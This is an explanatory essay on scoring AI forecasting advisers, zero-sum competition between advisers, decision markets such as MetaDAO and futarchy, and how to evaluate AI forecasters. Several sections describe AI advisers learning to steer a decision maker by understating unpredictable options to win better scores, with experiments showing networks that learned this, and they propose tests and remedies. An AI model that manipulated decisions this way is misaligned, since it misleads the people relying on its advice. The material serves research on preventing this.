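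For the access law, the evidence could be a small secret trial of outside evaluators. Suppose the trial goes well with probability 2/3 if the law would prevent a serious incident, and with probability 1/3 if it would not. An adviser who gives the law a chance *q* of preventing an incident should then forecast

*f* = (2/3)*q* + (1/3)(1 − *q*) = 1/3 + *q*/3

for the trial. If *q* is 0.5, *f* is also 0.5, and if *q* is 0.8, *f* is 0.6. The government can work backwards from the answer using *q* = 3*f* − 1. The result of the trial is already fixed, so the adviser can't make it more predictable by steering the government.

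This calculation also shows the weakness of a noisy proxy. An error of 1 percentage point in *f* becomes an error of 3 points in *q*. The Brier penalty for misstating *q* is a ninth of what it would be if the government scored *q* directly, so the adviser has less reason to estimate *q* carefully.

The government has to know how reliable the trial is or learn it from many similar decisions. A simulated decision maker learned it this way in Wang and Pfeiffer's tests, and the method performed nearly as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's information. But a government has only one access law to learn from. The trial must also be independent of the advisers' evidence, apart from what both reveal about the law. Otherwise the method can reward shared mistakes, as reciprocal scoring can.

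A decision maker who has no evidence of her own could keep one expert out of the forecasting and pay that expert a share of the result to supply it. Or she could get the evidence from two experts kept out of the forecasting, rewarding them for agreeing with each other, with a penalty, based on earlier tasks, for agreeing blindly. Both methods fail if the experts who supply the evidence collude with those who forecast it.

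### Advisers in competition

Othman and Sandholm's proof concerns a single adviser. Hudson shows that a decision maker with two or more can always take the best option and still use a symmetric score. Each adviser receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

payment to adviser *i* = *s*(*i*'s forecast) − average of *s*(each other adviser's forecast),

where *s* is a proper scoring rule, applied only to the option taken. The payments add up to zero. An easy question raises everyone's score by the same amount, so no adviser gains by steering the decision maker towards one.

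The decision maker also needs a suitable decision rule for choosing an option from the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker is optimistic. She judges each option only by its most favourable forecast and picks the option whose most favourable forecast is best.

In the earlier example, the two options have 0.5 and 0.25 chances of a good outcome. If both advisers understate option 1 at 0.2, the decision maker takes option 2 and each adviser scores zero. If one of them instead truthfully reported 0.5, the decision maker would take option 1, and that adviser would expect to beat its rival by 0.22 in logarithmic score. An adviser who exaggerates also expects to lose. If one gives option 2 a 0.6 chance, the decision maker takes that option, and a rival who honestly reports 0.25 expects to win by 0.25. The rival's honesty doesn't change the choice, because the decision maker uses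 only the more favourable forecast.

Hudson's proof generalises this. In any equilibrium, every adviser expects a payment of zero, because the payments add up to zero and any adviser could match the others. If an adviser's lie led to a worse option, another adviser could expect more than zero by being honest, so that would not be an equilibrium. The advisers must therefore all be honest about the best option, and the decision maker takes it. Hudson also proves that every symmetric scoring rule with this property must be zero-sum. An incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer would have to build it in.

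Advisers have no reason to lie about the options not taken, but little reason to forecast them accurately. A decision maker who wants good forecasts for several options can choose at random among those she finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires her to risk a disastrous option. If the list of options is long, she can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half contains the better choice, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

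The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If one adviser knows more than another, it may want to steer the decision towards the option its rival is most wrong about. Suppose adviser A correctly believes that the chance of a good outcome is 0.60 for option 1 and 0.30 for option 2, while adviser B says 0.50 and 0.55. A may then want option 2 to be chosen, even though it is the worse option, because B's forecast is off by 0.25 for option 2 and only 0.10 for option 1.

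| A's report for option 1 | Best forecasts for options 1 and 2 | Option taken | A's expected lead over B in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.60 and 0.55 | 1 | (0.50 − 0.60)² = 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.55 | 2 | (0.55 − 0.30)² = 0.0625 |

If A can guess what B will say, it does better by hiding the merits of option 1, and the decision maker gets the worse option. Hudson thinks the assumption is less worrying when both forecasts come from the same AI model, because they then share the same knowledge. But they would also share the same mistakes, and neither could gain by correcting them. Competition doesn't remove outside interests either. If every adviser belongs to a company that the law would bind, all of them may prefer to understate the law's benefits.

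Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight options and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker mostly took the options with the best forecasts. In training, the networks could raise their scores by changing the decision maker's choice as well as by predicting better. Networks without a rival became the most accurate about the options taken. But their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When rival networks received zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising.

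A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer the decision maker. Zero-sum training reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive did, as long as the competing forecasts differed. Hudson made them differ by randomly switching off parts of the same network. The results held under other scoring and decision rules. The results are encouraging, but every network saw the same facts, so the experiments barely test what happens when one adviser knows more than another.

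### When training for accuracy creates the incentive

Whether an AI adviser will steer decisions to improve its score depends on whether training ever rewarded it for changing one. An adviser whose score is measured hasn't necessarily been trained to seek a good score. Most forecasting systems learn from questions that have already resolved. The outcomes are fixed, so a system can improve its score only by predicting better, and this training doesn't directly reward steering.

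Training an adviser on its live advice can teach it to influence decisions. Suppose a government acts on an adviser's forecasts, and the developer then strengthens whatever behaviour led to good scores. If the adviser once understated a promising option's prospects by chance, and the government chose a more predictable option instead, the good score would reinforce the understatement, even if nobody intended it. The programs in the urn experiment learned by this sort of trial and error, and they became manipulative under the fixed rule. If the developer instead only adjusts each scored forecast towards the outcome that followed, the training takes the government's choice as given and doesn't directly reward influence over it.

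Hudson lists other ways in which the incentive could appear:

- A system may consider several possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, including the effect on the decision.
- Developers or customers may keep the systems with the best records, which favours any that happen to steer.
- A system that learned to seek good scores on historical questions may go on seeking them once it notices that its forecasts affect events.
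- Future developers may build powerful models by methods that don't adjust them in small steps towards better scores.

The second could apply to a ministry that simply renews its contract with whichever adviser has the best Brier score. The third is the hardest to assess because a system that learned to predict would behave the same on historical questions as one that learned to seek high scores.

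A brief search found no tests of this incentive on language models from 2025 or 2026, so the experimental evidence here comes from much simpler programs. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could give a model the same facts about two options twice, telling it once that its forecasts will decide which option somebody takes, and once that a coin flip will. Both times, the instructions would say that only the forecast for the option taken will be scored. If the model gave lower forecasts for good but unpredictable options when its forecasts decided than when the coin did, that would suggest it was steering the decision. The researcher would also need to repeat the test after training the model on such scores, since a model without that training might not respond to the incentive.

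For a single decision such as the access law, competition between advisers without a stake seems the most practical method, because the government can always follow the best forecast and doesn't have to decide in advance how much each goal is worth. For many small, similar decisions, choosing at random is easier to defend, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the advisers knowing the same things.

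| Method | Payment | What it demands | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (Chen and colleagues) | Score divided by the probability of the option taken | A positive probability for every option | Sometimes taking a worse option, and very uneven payments |
| Payment for results (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | A share of the value of the outcome | A goal that the contract can state and measure | No probabilities to check |
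| Compensation (Boutilier) | Score minus the adviser's benefit from the decision | Knowledge of the adviser's stake, and an event that the decision doesn't affect | Large payments if interests conflict |
| Proxy (Wang and Pfeiffer) | Score against separate evidence | Independent evidence of known reliability, and no collusion | Weaker incentives if the evidence is noisy |
| Competition (Hudson) | Score minus the average score of the other advisers | At least two advisers with the same knowledge and no outside stake | Little incentive for accuracy about options not taken |

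## Running a decision market

A decision market lets anyone advise by trading, whereas a government that pays advisers has to choose them first. People whose trades turn out well earn money from those whose trades do not. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson describes the decision market as a combination of two older ideas. Economists already knew that speculative markets were good at pooling what many people know, and decision theorists could calculate what a piece of information was worth to someone making a decision. Hanson combined these ideas around 1996, as a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology. For years he pitched decision markets to people who came to him about prediction markets, but most lost interest because they wanted to bet on topics in the news.

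He published an article on decision markets in 1999, which Hajjar (2024), in *Futarchy, Today*, sums up as a prediction market plus a decision rule. A working paper followed in 2000, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, in which Hanson proposed running a government this way and called the system futarchy. Its basic rules are short:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which officials calculate after the fact.
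2. Anyone may propose a policy.
3. Traders bet on future welfare, once on the supposition that the policy becomes law and once on the supposition that it does not.
4. If the market clearly estimates that welfare would be higher with the policy, it becomes law.

Under futarchy, parliament in the evaluator example would vote on how much weight to give a serious incident relative to slower releases of new models, rather than on the access law itself. Traders would then estimate which policy would do best by that standard.

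No national government has adopted futarchy. Most trials have been in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO keeps its money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and carries out its decisions through programs on that ledger. Its owners hold tokens that they can trade like shares. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) was discussing futarchy as a way to run DAOs when hardly any existed.

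Most DAOs make decisions by voting, with one vote per token, and the problems with this explain some of the interest in markets. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a study which found that in 17 of 21 DAOs, fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled more than half the votes. Someone with a few tokens has almost no chance of deciding a vote, so she has little reason to study the proposal, but a market would pay her for spotting a mistake.

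### One decision from start to finish

The best-known working system is MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain. Suppose the outside evaluators in the earlier example are a DAO that uses MetaDAO's method and has 10 million tokens worth $1 each. Someone proposes spending $300,000 of the DAO's money on a laboratory for testing models during training.

1. **Proposal.** The proposer submits a description and a program that will pay out the 300,000 dollars. As Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* explains, every MetaDAO proposal contains such an instruction. The proposer also has to supply enough dollars and tokens for trading to start, which deters spam.
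2. **Split.** MetaDAO opens a pass market and a fail market. A trader who deposits 1,000 dollars gets 1,000 pass-dollars and 1,000 fail-dollars. Someone who deposits a token gets a pass-token and a fail-token.
3. **Trading.** The trader thinks that a token will be worth 1.06 dollars if the laboratory goes ahead. She spends her pass-dollars on 1,000 pass-tokens at 1.00 each and keeps her fail-dollars.
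4. **Averaging.** Trading lasts three days by default, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. The program records both prices throughout and averages them over time. The pass-token averages 1.04 dollars and the fail-token 1.00.
5. **Threshold.** The organisation has set a threshold of 3 per cent, the figure Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* uses in its own example. The pass price is 4 per cent higher, so the proposal passes.
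6. **Execution and refunds.** The program pays out the 300,000 dollars. Pass-tokens and pass-dollars become ordinary tokens and dollars, and the fail versions become worthless.

The trader therefore ends up with one of two holdings:

| Result | What she holds | Value by her own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal passes | 1,000 tokens | $1,060 |
| Proposal fails | Her original dollars | $1,000 |

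If the proposal fails, it is as if the trader had never bought anything. The tokens have this void rule for conditional bets built in, so nobody has to administer it.

Averaging makes last-minute manipulation expensive. If the pass price is 1.02 dollars for 71 hours and a supporter pushes it to 1.50 for the final hour, the average rises only to (71 × 1.02 + 1.50) / 72, or about 1.027, still below the threshold. MetaDAO also limits how fast the recorded price can move, so a sudden jump would raise the average even less.

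The threshold blocks some good proposals as well as bad ones. Three per cent of this organisation's value is 300,000 dollars, and the token price already reflects the laboratory's cost, because the money spent on it belongs to the token holders. A laboratory worth 200,000 dollars more than its cost would raise the price by only 2 per cent and be rejected. Smaller decisions, such as a 10,000-dollar contract, would barely change the price.

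The ordinary token keeps trading alongside the two conditional ones. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* gives example prices for a real proposal that MetaDAO build a site for launching new tokens: 1,000 dollars for the ordinary token, 1,100 for the pass version and 900 for the fail version. The ordinary price is halfway between the other two, which implies that traders give the proposal an even chance of passing. These prices make sense early on, but near the deadline, such a wide gap between the pass and fail prices would make passage almost certain, and the ordinary price should be close to 1,100.

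### How much people use these markets

MetaDAO opened in November 2023 and later turned to fundraising, offering investors in new projects some control over the money they put in. According to BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check*, its markets' decisions have required projects to liquidate their treasuries or destroy tokens against the founders' wishes. The founders would presumably have ignored the markets if they had only been advisory.

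Trading grew quickly from a very low base. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted $2.26 million in total trades from May 2024, when MetaDAO released its second version. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* gives $205,000 for the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million for the fourth, as the number of projects rose from two to eight. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. That is one company's count, and it can't be compared directly with Pine's 2025 figure of $219 million for the eight projects, which is the market value of their tokens.

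People bet far more on events they can't affect than they do in decision markets. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports more than $20 billion of trading on prediction markets in January 2026. Trading on MetaDAO proposals averaged $1.2 million a month in the previous quarter, less than a ten-thousandth of that.

### Grants at Optimism and Uniswap

The most informative trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, an organisation behind a family of linked blockchains called the Superchain. A play-money market and Optimism's usual Grants Council each chose five of the same 22 projects, and each chosen project was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The goal was to increase the money users deposited in the projects' programs on the Superchain over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives the market's forecasts for its five choices.

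| Project | Predicted increase | Grants Council's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Below 10 |

The predictions add up to about 239 million dollars. By one commenter's count, the actual increase was about 31 million, and Rocket Pool, the favourite, stayed at zero. To explain the error, Optimism suggests that forecasters had nothing to lose by inflating a number, that the market's starting level may have anchored them, and that supporters of a project could help it win a grant by bidding it up.

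The market still chose better than the Council by Optimism's measure, since deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more. Most of that came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the Council's top five by one point. The market also picked the worst performer of all the chosen projects. A commenter who had taken part in the Council's vote objected that voters had seen little more than a list of names, and suggested comparing the market with a random draw. Optimism replied that the Council had been free to collect applications as it normally does.

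Projects that are likely to grow are also not necessarily the ones that a grant will help. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tested whether the grants increased growth by comparing projects just above and below the cut-off. Polynomial, in fifth place, and Silo, in sixth, had almost identical forecasts, so luck largely determined which of them got a grant. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth. The sample was small, so the grants may still have helped.

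The market's question partly explains this. Traders forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and the projects with the highest forecasts won. A project that would have gained 47 million dollars anyway would therefore beat one that a grant could take from nothing to 10 million. One participant in *Futarchy experiment* also worried that the rule would favour whatever people expected to spread most aggressively, whether or not it was desirable.

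In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a token exchange, asked traders a better question: what would deposits be at each of four lending services with and without a grant of 100,000 dollars? The service with the largest difference won the grant. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than 70,000 dollars over five days. The winner, Morpho, then averaged 207 million dollars in deposits, 11.8 per cent more than forecast. This error was much smaller than Optimism's, but it comes from a single forecast of total deposits. The forecast for Morpho without the grant was void, so nobody knows how much of the 207 million dollars the grant brought in.

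### Rock, paper, scissors

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a best-of-seven series of rock-paper-scissors in which Manifold users let market prices choose their moves. In each round their opponent, a user called Tumbles, secretly committed to a move and then opened a market on each of the three possible replies. The reply with the highest price at the deadline became Manifold's move, and bets on the other two were void. Bets on the chosen move paid out if Manifold won the series. Tumbles could also trade, and so try to mislead the others, except in the last 12 hours of a round.

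Manifold won 4 to 3. Someone choosing moves at random would win such a series half the time. The close score makes the evidence even weaker, because a 4 to 3 result is only about 6 per cent more likely if the market has a 60 per cent chance of winning each decisive round than if it has a 50 per cent chance. The contest shows that strangers can run a decision market for seven rounds with a hostile insider taking part, but it provides almost no evidence about whether their choices were better than chance.

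### Too few traders

Every proposal needs two markets, which split the available money. Traders also have to understand conditional tokens before they can use them. MetaDAO's founder admitted underestimating how hard people find this in Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*. In a thin market, one person's order can move the price a long way, and the next trader may not arrive for days.

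Using token prices also avoids tying up traders' money for long. On MetaDAO, a trader gets ordinary tokens or her money back after a few days, and can sell the tokens immediately. A bet on a public outcome may take years to pay out. At 4 per cent interest, a dollar due at the end of 2050 is worth about 39 cents in January 2027. If a contract on losing control of AI by 2050 were mispriced by 2 cents, a trader who corrected the price would gain less than a cent per contract in today's money.

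Defenders point out that she can sell the contract before 2050, as soon as other people come round to her view. The market could also keep the stakes in a fund that earns interest. Both would help, though she can't count on others agreeing with her soon. Even with both, the contract's price would probably be too low, because a trader who correctly predicts a loss of control may be unable to use her winnings.

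### Manipulation

Hanson's standard answer to manipulation is that anyone who sees that a price is wrong can profit by trading against the manipulator, so the prospect of manipulation may even attract better-informed traders. MetaDAO's founders like to cite the case of Ben Hawkins, who proposed that the organisation sell him 50,000 dollars' worth of its tokens below the market price. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, he spent 250,000 dollars trying to get the proposal passed, and it failed.

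This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the attempt may have cost him far less than 250,000 dollars. Any money he put into pass-tokens came back to him when the proposal failed. This is also only one case, described by people with a stake in the system.

In a larger test in 2025, however, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades that shifted prices in 817 markets on Manifold. The prices moved back only partly, and the effect was still visible 60 days later. It was smaller in markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities. Manifold uses play money, so traders might have corrected the prices faster if they could have made real profits. But most decision markets so far have been small, and a new policy rarely has an outside forecast to check against. The Manifold newsletter rejects Hanson's answer for another reason, which is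 that manipulators can earn more elsewhere than they lose in the market over time.

### Proposers who exploit the rule

A proposer who stands to gain from passage can afford to lose money on the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, gives an example. A consultant asks a DAO for 1 million dollars for work that it doesn't need. Tokens would be worth 0.98 dollars if the proposal passed and 1.00 if it failed. The proposal passes only if the pass price is 2 per cent above the fail price, so the consultant has to hold the pass price at 1.02. He loses 4 cents on each pass-token he buys. If other traders sell him 10 million of them, he loses 400,000 dollars but collects 1 million. If the proposal fails, he gets his stake back.

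To make the scheme unprofitable, other traders would have to sell him more than 25 million tokens. If the payment accounts for the whole fall in value, 25 million is half of all the tokens. Many holders won't sell, even if they oppose the payment. A holder who sells her pass-tokens leaves the organisation if the proposal passes, and she may expect its tokens to eventually be worth much more than 1.02 dollars despite the waste.

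In another of the methods the essay describes, a supplier asks a DAO for 500,000 dollars for a service worth 100,000, and threatens to withdraw support that the DAO relies on if it refuses. Paying would lower the token price to 0.99, but the threat means refusing would lower it to 0.965, so the proposal passes comfortably. The market has compared the two options correctly, but a DAO known to pay in such cases will receive more threats.

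Vagueness can also protect a bad proposal. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a secretive deal is bad. If she bets against it, she would make 26,000 dollars if it is bad and lose 60,000 if it is good. On average she would lose 8,400 dollars, so she doesn't bet, even though she thinks the deal is probably bad. A proposer might also promise useful work but do it only if it costs less than propping up the price.

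A reader who is a member of the Kleros DAO replied that the danger is more theoretical than practical. He recalled a proposal to hire someone at an inflated salary, which might have cost the organisation 1 or 2 per cent of its value. If it had passed, he would have marked the token down by 5 to 10 per cent, because a DAO that approves one such payment will probably approve more. In the consultant's case, if a pass-token were worth 0.92 dollars instead of 0.98, he would lose 10 cents on each one he bought, and buying 10 million would wipe out his profit.

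Another participant answered that every proposal faces the same threshold, so approving one doesn't make the next easier to pass. Passage might only reveal that the DAO had always been easy to exploit, which is decision selection bias again. That is correct, but the low price would still stop the consultant. It could also stop a good proposal whose success would reveal something unwelcome.

### Gatekeepers

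The essay recommends letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal, which would increase selling. It also calls for reviewers to reject vague proposals and threats before trading starts. The reviewers would then have much of the power that the market was supposed to take from officials, since they could approve their own proposals and block their rivals'.

Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* describes a group of MetaDAO key holders directed by the company that develops the software. Any three of them can together cancel or remove proposals and change the code. According to the filing, no individual has a privileged role in governance, which seems to conflict with those powers. MetaDAO plans to give up the powers eventually.

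Communities can also use informal controls. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) quotes a suggestion from MetaDAO's discussions that people would mostly stop opening markets without prior debate if others shamed them for it. Such pressure may work in a small community, but it would be much weaker against an anonymous proposer who stood to gain a million dollars.

A government would find gatekeeping easier to accept, because ministers and parliaments already decide which bills get a hearing. For the access law, however, they might not put an option to the market if they didn't want it to win.

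### Why a token price suits a firm better than a public goal

Investors in a firm mostly want its value to rise, and a token or share price measures that value every day. The price also includes what traders expect in later years, so a three-day market can be used to judge a long project. Strnad argues that the price can even reflect matters that seem to have no correct answer, such as how much members value taking part in decisions. If enough people would pay more for a token that gives them a say, a proposal to remove it will lower the price.

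This works because people who dislike a firm's choices can sell their tokens or refuse to buy them, whereas citizens can't easily sell their share in a country. A government could ask traders how the access law would affect AI developers' share prices and get quick answers. But those prices would include the cost of complying with the law and leave out most of the harm that a runaway AI agent might do to strangers, so a developer's shares could fall even if the law made everyone else safer.

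The government would therefore need a welfare measure of its own, and officials would have to calculate it honestly for decades. Whoever controlled the formula could change the result of every market that used it. Hanson's defenders can fairly reply that governments already trade safety against growth without saying how much of one they would give up for the other. A published formula would at least show voters what their representatives had chosen. But any mistake in the formula would also affect policy more consistently under these markets than under a parliament.

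Token prices don't remove every obstacle for firms. In *Power Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says chief executives block markets on firm value because they don't want to lose control of big decisions, even when losing it would raise profits.

### AI traders

Strnad considers AI agents as a supplement to token voting, and they could help markets too. Suppose a trader expects to make 3 cents on each contract and can buy 500 before the price moves against her. The expected profit of $15 is too little to pay for an afternoon of her time, but it could cover the cost of having a language model read the proposal, the accounts and the proposer's record. Markets on small decisions that no person would bother to trade on might then have reasonable prices.

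However, cheap research doesn't reduce the cost of tying up money, and a large group of AI traders may have less information than its size suggests. If most of them use similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, as a panel of AI forecasters does, though in a market someone with better information could profit by correcting them. The consultant could also use AI to search for loopholes or to word his proposal so that models misread it.

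Actual decision markets have produced little evidence on any of this, because neither Optimism's findings nor Geer's account separates trades by AI from trades by people. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters. Each new account came with free play money, so one person with many accounts could have outbid everyone else. Real money removes that advantage, because splitting a thousand dollars among a hundred accounts doesn't buy any more contracts. A useful next test would run the same proposals through two markets, one with AI traders and one without, and compare the forecasts that resolve.

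### Binding and advisory markets

A market's result can be binding or advisory. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets’ Next Frontier* uses "decision market" only for the binding kind, but Hanson's original idea covers both. MetaDAO's markets are binding, apart from the key holders' powers. The Uniswap Foundation's *Announcing new grant to Butter for Conditional Funding Markets* describes a more cautious plan, in which the first version would be advisory and people would pay out the money by hand.

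If a market is binding, decision makers can't ignore an unwelcome price, and deciding as soon as trading closes limits decision selection bias. But a manipulator who moves the price is then certain to get the decision he wants. Always choosing the option with the best price also preserves the incentive Chen and colleagues found for the last trader to steer the decision.

With an advisory market, decision makers can disregard a price that looks manipulated, or weigh prices against things the measure leaves out. But decision selection bias is harder to avoid, because traders have to guess what the decision makers know. Hanson also suggests advisory markets for firms, which would estimate how each choice would affect a manager's own career, on the theory that managers would welcome advice that served their interests. Managers might well use such a market, but the company would benefit only as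 far as its interests matched theirs.

For a single access law, an advisory market seems better. The welfare measure would be new, trading would probably be thin, and AI developers would have millions of dollars at stake in the result. Parliament could publish the prices before it voted and require the minister to explain any decision that went against them. A foundation that makes dozens of similar grants a year has more reason to try a binding market, because it can limit the loss on any one grant and soon find out whether following the market leads to better grants than relying on its staff.

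## Judging an AI adviser by its forecasts

Suppose the government has used its AI adviser for three years and has several hundred resolved forecasts from it on elections, foreign laws and AI incidents. It wants to know how far to trust the adviser on open questions. An average Brier score isn't enough to decide this, because it depends on how hard the questions were. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example that even a perfect record of predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive.

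### Choosing a baseline

The analyst therefore compares the adviser with a forecast that the government could have had without it, such as a market price or, for a bill in another country, the share of similar bills that passed. Murphy built a baseline from market prices and past frequencies and compared it with four AI systems on questions from late 2025. Only his own system beat the baseline overall by more than chance could easily explain, although two of the others had forecast only half of the questions. All four systems could see the market price before they answered the questions taken from markets, and an adviser that can see the price can score well just by repeating it.

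An adviser can also be useful when its forecasts are less accurate than the baseline. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) compared four language models, working without web search, with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. On 4,974 questions, the best model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, but a blend of the two was 3.35 per cent better than the existing forecasts alone. Blending helps if the crowd's forecasts tend to be too high when the model's are lower and too low when the model's are higher. If the crowd gives an event a 70 per cent chance, the model gives it 55 per cent, and past results justify moving a tenth of the way towards the model, the blended forecast is 68.5 per cent. The models had about half as much to add when given the crowd's forecast first, so the analyst should get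 the adviser's forecast before showing it the crowd's.

### How many resolved questions are enough

The adviser and the baseline should answer the same questions. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in scores, and a paired comparison removes this variation. For each question, the analyst subtracts one Brier score from the other, then averages the differences.

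Suppose she wants to detect an average difference of 0.01. This is a gap worth knowing about, since the Forecasting Research Institute, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, equated 0.017 with about a year of progress in language models. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of resolved questions she needs is

n = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384.

With 384 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is 0.01 either way. If the real difference is exactly 0.01, the measured difference will fall below 0.01 about half the time, and she will then be unable to rule out chance. To detect the difference 80 per cent of the time, she needs about 785 questions, because the 1.96 in the calculation becomes 1.96 + 0.84. She needs more if some questions are void.

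| Aim | Resolved questions | Questions to ask if 70% are void |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.01 half the time | 384 | 1,280 |
| Detect a difference of 0.01 in 80% of cases | 785 | about 2,620 |
| Detect a difference of 0.02 in 80% of cases | 196 | about 650 |

Without pairing, the comparison requires many more questions. If two advisers answered different questions and each one's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, each would need about 3,070 resolved questions to meet even the standard in the first row.

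These figures assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI policy often aren't. One large incident could settle twenty questions about twenty countries, and an adviser that did better on one of them would probably do better on the rest. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

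independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, 785 questions are worth about 164. Even ordinary test sets contain such groups. Murphy's 791 outcomes came from 355 distinct questions, partly because a question about a data series can resolve on several dates. The analyst should therefore treat each group as one unit when she calculates the margin of error.

She also needs to check calibration, which again takes many questions. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of 50 independent events a 70 per cent chance, anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent of them could easily happen. With enough data, she can correct an adviser whose probabilities are consistently too high or too extreme. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into the frequencies that followed them. According to the Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), this improved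 forecasting bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is more than the 0.01 the analyst hopes to detect, so she should use earlier questions to correct both sides before comparing them. Otherwise she might reject the better-informed adviser because of a calibration error she could have corrected.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It has "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first model to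 rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results. Dataset questions suit AI systems because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often things usually happen.

Finding two scores "indistinguishable" doesn't show that they are equal, especially with few questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public code, counts only 57 resolved market questions behind the superforecasters' score, along with 521 dataset questions. Even if both sides had answered the same 57 questions, a standard deviation of 0.1 would leave a margin of error of 0.026, and they actually answered different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in mid-2024, so the benchmark has to adjust for the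 difficulty of the questions the AI systems now get. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also lists this problem among its caveats and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten of its professional forecasters with a team of ten bots on the same 99 questions. It picked the bots by their results on other questions, which avoided selecting bots that had just been lucky on these. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better.

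| Question type | Bots' score, spring 2025 | Bots' score, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| All | −20.0 | −1.3 |

The margin of error for the last figure runs from −4.9 to +2.4, so the professionals' remaining lead could be chance. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numeric questions, too few to conclude much about question types. Individual bots still looked weaker, since nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot.

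On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is probably lucky as well as good. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies makes a similar point about recent tournaments, comparing them to exhibition matches.

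Markets have been harder to beat. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 past Polymarket events. All 12 did worse than the market prices, even with news search tools. These were general models rather than specialised forecasting systems, which may explain part of the gap. On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems therefore seem roughly as good as very good human forecasters, but there is little evidence that they are better.

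### Conditional and policy questions

Almost none of this evidence concerns the forecasts a government most needs. Metaculus describes questions about Tesla's quarterly deliveries and a stock-market filing by OpenAI as typical of its tournament. The September cup included a question on whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres, but an adviser could forecast well whether governments will adopt such a policy without knowing what it would do.

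News coverage can distort even forecasts of whether a policy will be adopted. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave 2025 models news articles to read before forecasting. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June. Without the news, a model correctly forecast that they would not. After reading headlines that called such a rise likely, it forecast that they would. A model that predicts a policy because people are talking about it would be a poor guide to whether parliament will pass the access law.

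The Forecasting Research Institute has tested AI systems on conditional questions. Alexander, who spoke with its staff, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new benchmark.

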